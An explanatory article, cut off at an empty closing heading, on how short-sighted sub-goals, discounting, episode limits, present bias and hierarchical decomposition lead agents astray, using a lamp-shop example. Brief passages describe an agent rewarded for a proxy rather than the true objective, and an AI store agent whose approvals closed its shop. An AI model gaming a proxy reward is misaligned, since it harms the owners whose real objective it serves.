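# How short-sighted choice of sub-goals undermines an agent's main objective

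## What does it mean for a sub-goal to pay now and cost later?

A sub-goal is an aim that an agent adopts because it expects the aim to serve its main objective. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Sub-goals make large undertakings manageable, but the one that brings the greatest immediate benefit may damage the main objective. Organisation researchers have long described this pattern. March and Levinthal (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, give the example of Ford, which drove down the cost of its Model T and then found the change to the Model A so hard that it had to shut the factory for a considerable period. In artificial intelligence (AI), the problem arises mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. AI researchers also worry about the opposite case, in which far-sighted agents with very different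 final goals adopt some of the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources (the thesis of instrumental convergence).

### A shop and two suppliers

Suppose an agent runs a lamp shop for one year. It sells 100 lamps a week at $30 each, and every week it orders the next hundred from one of two suppliers. The cheap supplier charges $15 a lamp. The reliable supplier charges $20, and its lamps work. Of every hundred cheap lamps 30 fail, and twelve weeks after buying them the customers bring them back for a full refund. Rent and wages are the same either way, so the sums below leave them out. (All the figures are invented.)

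| | Always the cheap supplier | Always the reliable supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per week, weeks 1–12 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Profit per week, weeks 13–52 | $600 | $1,000 |
| Profit for the year | $42,000 | $52,000 |
| Refunds still to come after the year ends | $10,800 | $0 |

For the first twelve weeks, the cheap supplier leaves the shop $500 a week better off. Then the refunds start, and the early gain is gone by the end of week 27. By the end of the year, the shop is $10,000 worse off than it would have been with the more expensive lamps.

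The year's profit is the main objective here, the standard for judging the agent's whole course of action. "Get stock cheaply" is a sub-goal. The profit is a *terminal* goal because the agent wants it for its own sake, while cheap stock is an *instrumental* goal because the agent wants it only for what it leads to. (The owner presumably wants the profit for some further purpose, but the agent does not.) If the agent optimises the week's profit because the year's profit is not yet available, the weekly figure is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the main objective.

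Reinforcement learning has its own words for the rest. The *reward* is the number an agent receives for a single step, in this case one week's profit. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state it may find itself in. An *episode* is one run from start to end, here the year, and nothing that happens after its end earns or costs the agent anything. The sum the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, which the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook gives in its simplest form as

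G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₅₂

with one R for each week of the year.

In the opening chapter of *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) define the *value* of a state as roughly the total reward an agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. A state can yield little reward now and still have a high value, or the reverse. The shop at the end of week 12 is an example of the reverse. By buying cheap lamps, the agent has taken $6,000 more than it would have with reliable ones, but its customers now have 360 faulty lamps. Even if it changes supplier that evening, it will earn $40,000 less $10,800 in refunds, or $29,200, over the remaining forty weeks. With reliable lamps from the start, it would earn the full $40,000 over those weeks. So the agent has gained $6,000 in reward and lost $10,800 in value. The trouble is that the agent already has the $6,000 but can only estimate the $10,800.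 Sutton and Barto explain that rewards come more or less directly from the environment, while an agent has to keep estimating values from what it observes.

An agent's *horizon* is how far ahead consequences still affect its choice. The length of the episode matters too, as the bottom line of the table shows. An agent that maximises profit strictly within the year does best by ordering reliable lamps for forty weeks and cheap ones for the last twelve. This earns $58,000, more than either column of the table, but it leaves $10,800 of refunds to whoever runs the shop next year, so a one-year episode is too short if the owner means to keep the shop.

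### Why agents use sub-goals at all

The safest way to plan would be to compare whole years, without sub-goals. But two suppliers and 52 weekly orders allow 2⁵² possible sequences, about 4.5 quadrillion, and the real shop also has to decide on prices, opening hours and staff. Planning thirteen four-week periods separately leaves only 13 × 16 = 208 sequences to compare. However, each plan then leaves out the refunds on lamps sold in that period, because no lamp comes back until the period is over.

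Cleverer methods than brute enumeration exist, but planning still quickly becomes intractable as it reaches further into the future, covers more possible states or involves more uncertainty. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, start from this observation and propose that people choose sub-goals to reduce the computation needed while still performing the task well. In their example, you walk from work to the post office by way of your usual café, even though a more direct route may exist, because you know the way to the café and can easily work out the rest from there. Their model penalizes a plan for each step and for the computing time needed to find it, so a slightly longer route can score better. The benefit depends on how the agent searches. In one of their simulations, a midpoint sub-goal reduced the work of two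 systematic search methods but increased the work of a random walk, which would often have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint. They also repeat an older warning that splitting a task badly can make it harder.

Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, measured how much sub-goals reduce the work of planning. They had a computer program plan how to rebuild 500 block towers, under the rule that a block stays where it lands. When it searched directly over block placements, the program examined about 1,340 arrangements per tower on average (a loose estimate, with a 95% interval from roughly 320 to 2,730). With sub-goals such as "finish this section first", it examined between 9 and 14. But choosing the sub-goals also took work, which offset part of this reduction. The simplest method considered about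 111 candidate sub-goals per tower, and a more careful one considered about 1,141.

The other reason for sub-goals is that the final outcome comes too late, and carries too little information, to learn from. At the end of the year our shop agent receives one figure, $42,000, which doesn't show the separate effects of the lamps, the prices, and the week it closed for stocktaking. Marvin Minsky described this difficulty, known as the credit assignment problem, in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most decision problems take a long time to finish and give late feedback with little insight into which actions caused it. An agent then can't easily tell a good decision from good luck. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, still call learning from sparse and delayed feedback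 over long tasks an open challenge.

Rewards for sub-goals along the way ease the problem, and today's AI agents use them for this purpose. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) added rewards for reaching milestones when training agents to carry out tasks on websites, where the only reward is normally a yes or no at the end. The success rate of a small open model, Gemma3-12B, rose from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of such tasks. That gain reflects the whole training procedure, and the milestones are only one part of it. The previous best open system, WebRL, was also trained by reinforcement learning and scored 38.4%, so the milestones themselves may account for a few points, which is still a good reason to use them.

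*MIRA* (2026) traces the formal version of a sub-goal to the "options" that Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999. An option consists of a set of states in which the agent may start, a policy to follow, and a condition that ends the attempt. In the shop, a restocking option might start when fewer than fifty lamps are left, follow some rule for ordering, and end when the shelves are full, even if the lamps on them will fail in twelve weeks.

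### Four causes of the same bad choice

An agent that orders the cheap lamps all year has plainly gone wrong, but we can't tell how from the order book, because at least four faults would produce the same orders.

The agent may be impatient. It can know about the refunds and still give them little weight, because it values a dollar less the later that dollar is gained or lost. The *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less for each step of delay. Suppose a cheap lamp saves $5 today and costs on average $9 in refunds twelve weeks later. With steep enough discounting, the $5 outweighs the $9. The agent's forecast and arithmetic are both right, so changing its choice requires changing how much weight it gives to later dollars, not giving it more information.

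Even a perfectly patient agent can place the same order if it settles each sub-goal without regard to the rest. Suppose it divides the work into buying, selling and handling returns, and looks for the best way to do each. The best way to buy, taken alone, is to pay $15. When Binder and colleagues' tower-building program considered only the next sub-goal, in 68% of cases it picked one that was solvable but left the tower impossible to finish. Considering one sub-goal further ahead cut that to 17%. The patient agent needs a way of choosing that accounts for how one sub-goal changes the prospects of the others.

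Or the fault may lie with the owner, who pays the agent a bonus for every dollar it saves on stock. The agent is then rewarded for the sub-goal itself, and refunds don't reduce its bonus, even if it foresees them. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them while losing the game. The cure is to reward something other than the sub-goal. Something similar can happen without an explicit bonus scheme. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) say in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that when systems break an objective into smaller goals, they create subsystems that optimise those goals, and these subsystems can end up steering the system in place of the original objective.

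An agent can have none of these faults and still choose badly. One such agent is patient, considers the shop as a whole, and is rewarded only for the year's profit. In week ten, its records show that the cheap lamps have earned $1,500 a week and none have been returned. Projected over the year, that is $78,000, against $52,000 from the reliable supplier, so it orders more cheap lamps. It has misjudged the later result because it relied on early measurements. It needs better evidence, which it could get by waiting for week 13 or by leaving a few lamps on day and night to see how many fail.

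These failures are not all short-sightedness, and a longer view makes matters worse for the misled agent. The cheap supplier seems to be ahead by $500 over one week and by $26,000 over the full year, so looking further ahead makes this agent more confident in its mistake. The agent on a bonus will use a longer horizon to collect more bonuses. Revealing the true failure rate corrects the misled agent immediately but does nothing for the impatient one. The remedies can also conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues note that optimising over long timescales reduces the ability to test a system rapidly and repeatedly, so making an agent more patient can leave it, or its designers, more dependent on early measurements.

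March and Levinthal similarly distinguished between organisations' tendencies to ignore the long run, ignore the larger picture and overlook failures. The first two match faults described above fairly well and the third matches one loosely, but their list has no equivalent of the misplaced bonus. They attributed these tendencies to learning itself. People and firms get better at what they already do, which benefits them immediately, and so neglect what they may need later. This could happen even in an organisation whose managers are patient.

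The causes are hard to tell apart in real cases. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs has put an AI agent, Luna, in charge of a shop in San Francisco, with $100,000 and a three-year lease. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing a New York Times report, put the business $62,000 down after four months. Luna had approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and closed. Each approval settled the immediate request, but those that closed the shop also lost the sales it would have made in that time. Luna may have given those sales little weight, or may never have connected the staff schedule with sales. It may also just have been bad at the job, a fifth possibility to consider when diagnosing short-sightedness.

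### When the early gain is worth the later cost

A choice with a later cost is bad only if another available option would have served the main objective better, counting all later effects. If 10 in every hundred cheap lamps failed and the rest of the example stayed the same, the agent would still pay $12,000 in refunds within the year. But the cheap supplier would yield $66,000, compared with $52,000 from the other supplier, so the agent would be right to use it. The break-even point is one failure in six, where the average refund per lamp equals the $5 saved.

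Sometimes an agent needs the early gain to keep its main objective within reach. Suppose the shop owes $5,500 at the end of week 4 and closes for good if it can't pay. Reliable lamps will have earned $4,000 by then and cheap ones $6,000. An agent that buys cheap lamps for four weeks and then switches earns $1,600 less over the year than a shop that never had the debt, but it stays open. March and Levinthal argue that any plan for the future has to treat short-run survival as a constraint, but they add that the only strategies that secure survival now may guarantee failure later.

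Binder and colleagues observe that going for immediate progress without looking ahead takes little effort and works well when an agent can solve a problem bit by bit and easily correct its mistakes. In the shop, each week of cheap lamps loses $400 on balance. If faulty lamps came back after one week, the agent could try the cheap supplier, see the refunds and switch, losing about $400. Because they take twelve weeks, it has lost $4,800 before the first customer returns a broken lamp.

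## How does discounting decide whether a later cost counts?

The discount factor γ applies once for every step of delay, so a loss of c after T steps counts only as γ^T × c. If an action brings a gain of 1 now and a cost of c after T steps, the agent accepts it when

γ^T × c < 1, which is the same as c < 1/γ^T.

The cheap lamp saves $5 now and costs an average of $9 in refunds twelve weeks later, so the impatient shop agent buys it when γ^12 is less than 5/9, or when the weekly γ is below about 0.952. At γ = 0.95, the agent counts the refunds as $4.86 and buys the cheap lamp. At γ = 0.96, it counts them as $5.51 and buys the reliable one.

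Some discounting is reasonable, because a dollar today can earn interest and a dollar promised for next year may never arrive. But an interest rate of about 5% a year corresponds to a weekly γ of 0.999, which reduces the refunds only slightly, to $8.89. At a weekly γ of 0.95, a dollar due in a year is worth seven cents today.

### An agent less patient than its owner

Suppose the owner's discount factor γ is 0.999 per step and the agent's is 0.95, and an action brings a reward of 1 now and a cost of c after 100 steps. The owner would reject any cost above about 1.1, but the agent accepts costs of up to about 169. If the cost is 50, the agent discounts it to 0.30 and expects a net gain of 0.70, while the owner discounts it to 45 and expects a net loss of 44. If the action is available at every step, the agent takes it every time. The owner gains 1 per step for the first 100 steps, then loses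 49 per step.

The table gives the largest later cost that is worth accepting for a gain of 1 now.

| Delay | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 50 steps | 13.0 | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| 100 steps | 169 | 2.73 | 1.11 |
| 200 steps | 28,500 | 7.46 | 1.22 |

A small change in the discount factor can greatly change how large a later cost the agent will accept. At 200 steps, a factor of 0.95 allows a cost almost 4,000 times as large as a factor of 0.99 does. The owner could deter the agent by imposing a penalty at the time of the action. In the example with a cost of 50, a penalty slightly above 0.70 would be enough. But the owner then has to know in advance which actions have late costs.

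### How far ahead the agent looks

Researchers often summarise a discount factor by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). This is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, and it comes to 20 steps for γ = 0.95, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. Some planning programs search only that many steps ahead, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) note in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. A step can be any length of time, so a γ of 0.999 gives a horizon of about 19 years for a shop that orders weekly but about 17 minutes for a program that acts every second.

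The weights shrink gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon, where a reward still has a weight of roughly 0.37. The agent with a weekly γ of 0.95 buys the cheap lamps even though its horizon is 20 weeks and the refunds take only twelve. The horizon is a rough measure of patience, and we need the threshold to tell whether a particular cost will deter the agent.

Small changes in the discount factor γ can greatly change behaviour. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two agents on toy problems where gathering information before acting helps. One agent plans for reward alone, and the other also values information for its own sake. On two problems that require several observations, the agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9, and the information-valuing agent had no advantage at 0.95 either. At 0.99, its success rate was higher than the reward-only agent's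 by 7 percentage points on one problem and 22 on the other.

More patience doesn't always push a choice in the same direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the agent goes left if γ is very small or very large, and right if it is in between. It is easy to construct such a case. Let the left branch pay 3 now and 8 after two steps, and let the right branch pay 10 after one step. The left branch is then ahead by

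3 − 10γ + 8γ²,

which is zero at γ = 0.5 and at γ = 0.75. Below 0.5 the agent goes left for the immediate 3. Between the two values it goes right, and above 0.75 it goes left again, this time for the 8.

Above 0.75, the choice never changes again. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, studied the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted ones, and his general result is that in any problem with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, summarise a proof that works like the fork:

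1. The value of a fixed policy, as a function of γ, is one polynomial divided by another.
2. The difference between the values of two policies therefore has the same form. Either it is zero everywhere or it is zero at only finitely many values of γ.
3. There are finitely many policies and states, so among all these crossing points there is a largest one, and it lies below 1.
4. Beyond that point no two policies change places, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal all the way up to 1.

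Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as a level above which every policy that is optimal for the agent's γ stays optimal at every higher discount factor below 1. The agent therefore doesn't need to share the owner's exact γ, because the same policies are best for both if both values are above this level. For the action that brings 1 and costs 50 after 100 steps, the level is about 0.962. An agent with γ = 0.97 refuses that action, just as the owner does at 0.999.

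No single γ is high enough for every problem. If the later cost is 1.001 instead of 50, the γ needed for the agent to refuse the action rises to 0.99999. The owner would accept this action, so an agent patient enough to refuse it would be more patient than the owner wants. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound on the needed γ from a problem's rewards and transition probabilities, but using it requires knowing those numbers.

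### The end of the episode

A later cost is also left out of the sum if the episode ends before it arrives, as with the refunds on cheap lamps bought in the last twelve weeks of the shop's year. With any discount factor above zero, a large enough cost can still affect the choice, but a cost that arrives after the last step has no effect, whatever its size.

Discounting and episode length both limit how far ahead an agent looks, and the one that takes effect first matters more. At γ = 0.95, a cost 100 steps away has already lost more than 99% of its weight, so extending the episode from 1,000 steps to 10,000 would make almost no difference to an agent near the start. At γ = 1 the agent doesn't discount, so only the length of the episode limits how far ahead it looks.

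In a task that never ends, the undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite as long as each reward is bounded, and also guarantees that standard solution methods converge. A task with a fixed maximum length doesn't need discounting for these purposes, so γ can equal 1.

Language models are usually trained on tasks of the second kind. They write an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and reinforcement learning treats each token as an action. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for this kind of training use γ = 1, and people rarely try other values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models from people's judgements of their answers, reports the same of virtually all implementations of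 that method. Both describe published methods, which may differ from what some companies do internally.

In this training, an episode is usually a single answer. *Hista and Numca* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length, and the only reward comes then. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the end marker leads to a state that yields no further reward. With γ = 1, the final score counts in full for every token, however long the answer is, but nothing that happens after the answer counts. If a model advises the shop to buy the cheap lamps, the refunds come twelve weeks after its episode ends, so they can influence its training only if the person or program that scores the answer anticipates them.

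Not all implementations use γ = 1. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), some use a slightly lower γ when they estimate how much each token contributed, to make the estimates less noisy, but leave the final reward undiscounted. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) discounted the reward itself to make models reason more briefly. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small open model Qwen2.5 7B then used an average of 170 tokens per answer instead of 218, and its accuracy stayed at 91%. On the harder MATH set, its average answer shrank from 491 tokens to 385, and its accuracy fell from 64.8% to 64.6%.

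Ayoub and colleagues connect this to Blackwell's result, proving that for γ close enough to 1, the best policy is the most accurate one, and the shortest among equally accurate ones. In their experiments, they chose a γ that preserved each model's accuracy during training, so the results show only that some values below 1 can be used without reducing accuracy. Lowering γ further on another small model could reduce accuracy.

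Suppose a quick answer takes 100 tokens of reasoning and is right 90% of the time, while a careful one takes 500 tokens and is right 95% of the time. At γ = 0.9999, the careful answer has the higher average discounted reward. At γ = 0.9998, the quick one does, even though the effective horizon is 5,000 tokens, ten times the length of the careful answer.

The choice of γ may become more important as models work for longer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that discounting could become relevant again for agents that browse the web and run code, since their steps are separate decisions with different long-term consequences. For now, whether a later cost counts in ordinary language-model training depends on whether it occurs before the episode ends.

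### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

Looking further ahead helps an agent only if it can predict what will happen that far ahead. Jiang and colleagues showed that when an agent plans with an inaccurate model of its surroundings, lowering the γ it plans with can produce a policy that scores better under the owner's higher γ.

There are two discount factors. The evaluation factor, γ_eval, is part of the main objective and stays fixed. The planning factor, γ, is a setting of the agent's planning method that the designer can choose freely. The agent estimates from limited data where each action leads, finds the best policy for this estimated model using γ, and then uses that policy in the real world, where its value is calculated with γ_eval. The *planning loss* is how much less value this policy gets than the best possible policy, measured in the state where the gap is largest.

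For non-negative rewards of at most R_max, and a known reward function, Jiang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the planning loss is no greater than

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) × R_max + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × √( log(2·|S|·|A|·|Π| / δ) / 2n ).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how often the agent has tried each action in each state. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning γ, depending on where the actions lead. The first term is the loss from ignoring the far future, and it disappears when γ reaches γ_eval. The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more data.

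With γ_eval = 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from zero to 90 R_max and reduces the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the second term from 10,000 to 100. No policy can lose more than 100 R_max here, so with few data the bound is far too loose to predict an actual loss. It does show why an intermediate γ may be best, and why the best γ should rise with n.

A long horizon is dangerous because the number of candidate policies, |Π|, grows as γ rises. At γ = 0, a setting that some researchers propose for safety reasons, the agent takes the highest immediate reward in each state. Barring ties, only one policy does this, and mistakes about where actions lead can't affect it. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are candidates once γ is high enough. With that many candidates and little data, a policy may look best because of errors in the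 model, a problem known as overfitting.

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with γ_eval = 0.99. For each problem, the agent learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random actions, with 1,000 separate data sets for each amount. They then tried planning factors from 0 to 0.99 and recorded which gave the smallest loss. On average, the best γ was well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. The same relationship held within almost every individual problem. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replicated the finding that intermediate values do best. *POMRL* (2022) found that, like more data, more correct prior knowledge reduced the planner's loss and lengthened its best horizon.

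In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues limited how deeply a planner searched in RockSample, a standard test problem. The planner had an accurate simulator but could simulate only a limited number of futures. Whether it simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000, it earned the most at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. So too little computing time can have much the same effect as too little data.

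These results don't justify a short horizon everywhere. In the random problems, every action leads to one of five randomly chosen states out of ten, and rewards are spread over all of them. Good and bad rewards soon average out, so an agent probably loses little by ignoring what happens much later. The lamp shop has a single large cost after twelve weeks, and if the agent knows about it, a short horizon only makes the agent ignore it. A short horizon wouldn't help the misled agent from the previous section either, since the cheap lamps look better over one week as well as over a year. The case for a lower γ is strongest when the agent's long-range forecasts are mostly noise.

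A designer may not know in advance which discount factor suits the available data. Jiang and colleagues suggest cross-validation, which means planning with one part of the data and checking the policy against the rest. In their tests, none of the fixed discount factors 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 was best for every amount of data, but cross-validation came close to the best of them each time. They caution that this check is biased when there are few data and can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

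### When the agent changes its mind

All the agents above discount *exponentially*, meaning that each step of delay reduces an outcome's weight by the same proportion. If such an agent prefers $100 to an earlier $60, it will still prefer the $100 as both dates approach, because the ratio of their weights depends only on the time between them. In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz showed that other patterns of discounting lack this property. Under those patterns, a person can choose the best plan by today's weights and later abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened.

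Suppose an agent weights a reward D weeks away by 1/(1 + D), a form of *hyperbolic* discounting. It can have either $60 on a given day or $100 four weeks later.

| | Perceived value of the $60 | Perceived value of the $100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks before the day | 60/11 = $5.45 | 100/15 = $6.67 | wait for $100 |
| On the day | 60/1 = $60 | 100/5 = $20 | take $60 |

The preference reverses five weeks before the day. An exponential agent would choose the $100 at every date if its weekly γ were above 0.88, and the $60 at every date if it were below.

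People show such reversals. George Ainslie and V. Haendel reported in 1983 that a substantial number of their subjects preferred $50 immediately to $100 in six months, but did not prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine months. Individuals vary widely, though, and many learn to choose consistently.

In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) use a simpler rule to study how this affects long tasks. A *present-biased* agent counts costs and benefits in the current step in full and multiplies all later ones by the same factor β. In the lamp shop, an agent with β = 1/2 compares $5 saved now with refunds that it counts as $4.50, so it buys the cheap lamps. For next week's order, both amounts lie in the future, so it compares $2.50 with $4.50 and plans to buy reliable lamps. But when next week comes, the $5 saving is immediate and counts in full again, so the agent buys cheap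 lamps all year while always planning to switch the following week.

Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a network of points joined by one-way steps, each with a cost. The agent must reach a target point, t. It picks the route whose total cost looks lowest, counting the first step's cost in full and multiplying all later costs by β. It takes only the first step of that route, then calculates again. The agent is naive, meaning it doesn't foresee that it may change its mind. In their first example, β is 1/2 and there are three routes from the start, s.

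| Route | Costs of the steps | True total | Perceived at s | Perceived at c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s → a → b → t | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| s → c → d → t | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| s → c → e → t | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

At s, the agent perceives the middle route as having the lowest cost and goes to c, intending to continue to d. At c, the step to e has an immediate cost of only 2, and the 16 after it counts as 8. So the agent goes to e and then incurs the full 16. Its total cost is 26, when 20 would have been enough, and it has taken a route that it did not judge best at s.

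The waste can be far greater. Kleinberg and Oren adapt a story by the economist George Akerlof, who put off posting a parcel day after day. Suppose finishing a task costs 1 today and waiting is free, but the cost of finishing is multiplied by 1.9 each day. With β = 1/2, the agent halves tomorrow's cost, which makes it 0.95 times today's, and decides to finish tomorrow. The ratio is the same every day, so the agent keeps delaying until the deadline. After ten days of waiting the task costs 613, and after twenty about 376,000. In general, the cost can grow exponentially with the number of points in the network.

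Kleinberg and Oren prove that any network in which the agent's cost is exponentially larger than the minimum must contain a large copy of the parcel problem, which is a long series of chances to postpone with an exit to the goal at each one. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) confirms their conjecture that this structure is the worst case. A present-biased agent is therefore much safer with a task that offers few chances to postpone.

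Removing options can help too. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week costs her 1 with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both, and passing the course is worth 16. With β = 1/2, she plans to do both projects in the last week. When that week comes, the work costs 9 and she counts the reward as 8, so she drops the course. If the instructor requires the first project by the end of week two, she does one in each of the last two weeks and passes. An agent with consistent preferences never gains from losing an option in this way.

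An agent that foresees its own bias also does better in the worst case than a naive agent. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) proves that such an agent's total cost is never more than 1/β times the minimum, so at most double when β is 1/2. In some networks, however, its cost is higher than a naive agent's.

Standard reinforcement learning discounts exponentially, so its formula doesn't produce these reversals. An owner who sees only orders for cheap lamps can't tell whether an agent is present-biased or steadily impatient. To find out, the owner could offer the agent a contract that commits the shop to reliable lamps from next week. The present-biased agent would sign it, but the steadily impatient agent, with a weekly γ of 0.95, would refuse because it prefers cheap lamps for next week too.

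## How can an agent that values the future still choose badly, one sub-goal at a time?

Even an agent that doesn't discount future rewards can end up buying the cheap lamps. It may choose each sub-goal separately, or it may compare the rewards of its options without noticing that its own choices are changing those rewards.

### Undoing one sub-goal to reach the next

In the early 1970s, Gerald Sussman described a puzzle that the planning programs of the time could not solve. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. Moving one block at a time, the program has to build a tower with A on B and B on C.

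The planner splits the task into two sub-goals, "A on B" and "B on C", and finishes one before it starts the other. Suppose it begins with "A on B". It moves C to the table and puts A on B, which is the shortest way to reach that sub-goal. But B can't move to C while A is on top of it, so the planner has to take A off again, which undoes the first sub-goal. It then puts B on C and A back on B, for a total of five moves.

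Starting with "B on C" is worse. The planner achieves this in one move, but A is now under both C and B. To free A, the planner takes off B, which undoes the first sub-goal, and then C. It then puts A on B. To restore "B on C", it has to take A off, put B on C and put A back on B, which brings the total to seven moves.

The best plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B. The first and last moves serve "A on B", and the middle one serves "B on C". A planner that completes one sub-goal before starting the other can't find this plan, whichever it does first. The planner gives early and late moves equal weight, so impatience doesn't explain the failure.

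Later planners avoid the problem by leaving the order of the moves open until a conflict forces a decision. Such a planner lists the three moves and checks each against the others. Putting A on B would trap B, so B has to move first. Putting B on C would trap C, which has to come off A, so C has to move before B, and the only possible order is C, B, A.

In Sussman's puzzle, the mistake adds a few moves, because the planner can always lift a block again. In the towers that Binder and colleagues studied, blocks stayed where they landed, so a badly chosen sub-goal could make the tower impossible to finish.

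An agent that works on one sub-goal at a time can also miss an action that would serve two of them. Correa, Callaway and colleagues, in *Compositional subgoal representations*, propose that people avoid this by pursuing several sub-goals together. Their model explained people's behaviour better than a model that pursues one sub-goal at a time or a limited search without sub-goals. They also found a limit to how many sub-goals a person can pursue at once, which varied between individuals. People are therefore less rigid than Sussman's planner, but in a large enough task they too will have to handle some sub-goals separately.

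### The nearest door

A planner that has to take apart a tower it built at least runs into the conflict between its sub-goals, but a learning agent can reach its goal every time without ever finding out that other sub-goals would have worked better.

Suppose a robot has to leave a room with two doors and reach a goal outside. It loses one point for every step and doesn't discount future rewards.

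| | Near door | Far door |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the door | 2 | 5 |
| Steps from the door to the goal | 10 | 2 |
| Whole journey | 12 | 7 |

A programmer divides the journey into two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the goal". The first ends when the robot passes through either door. Counting only the steps in this subtask, leaving by the near door scores −2 and leaving by the far door scores −5, so the robot learns to use the near door. It then takes the shortest path from there to the goal. Each subtask is solved optimally on its own, but the whole journey is five steps longer than necessary.

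Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, named this kind of solution *recursively optimal*. A recursively optimal policy solves each subtask as well as possible, given how it solves the smaller subtasks inside that one. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest total reward of all the policies that the programmer's division of the task allows. In the two-door room, the division allows the robot to leave by either door, so the hierarchically optimal policy takes seven steps, while the recursively optimal one takes twelve.

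Even a hierarchically optimal policy may not be the best policy overall. If the programmer had defined the first subtask as "go to the near door", no policy that followed that division of the task could take fewer than twelve steps.

More practice doesn't help the robot. Dietterich's learning method, MAXQ-Q, breaks a task into subtasks and learns a separate value for each, and he proves that it converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy. So if the programmer gives no preference between the doors, the robot will settle on the near one. If both doors were two steps away, they would get the same score within the subtask, although one leads to a much longer walk. MAXQ-Q would break the tie by a fixed order that doesn't depend on what comes after.

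Crediting the subtask with the value of the place where it ends fixes this. The near door leaves ten steps to go, so its exit is worth −10, and the far door's exit is worth −2. Leaving by the near door now scores −2 − 10 = −12, and leaving by the far door scores −5 − 2 = −7, so the robot takes the far door. Dietterich calls this extra credit a *pseudo-reward* because the agent uses it only for learning and it isn't part of the main objective. In his example of a two-room maze, the exits are worth −2 and −6, and crediting them makes the recursively optimal policy the best policy overall.

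The credits don't have to be exact. The far door is three steps further away, so the robot chooses correctly from where it stands if the guess puts the far door's exit more than three points ahead. But someone still has to supply the guess, and the true value of an exit depends on how well the agent handles the rest of the task, which it is still learning. Dietterich describes a method that Dean and Lin published in 1995. It starts with guesses, solves all the subtasks, corrects the guesses from the result and repeats. This reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but repeatedly solving the subtasks may take as long as learning the whole task without them.

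In his own experiments, Dietterich used a much cruder method. He marked some endings of each subtask as good and gave them a credit of 0, and gave every other ending a large fixed penalty, such as −100. This worked very well on the problems he tried, but in the two-door room the programmer would have to know in advance that the far door is the right one.

He also found it easy to choose the wrong conditions for ending a subtask. Suppose the robot in his maze may walk back into the first room, and the programmer lets the second room's subtask end when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot moves back and forth between the two rooms forever, completing a subtask each time it leaves one.

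### What the repair costs

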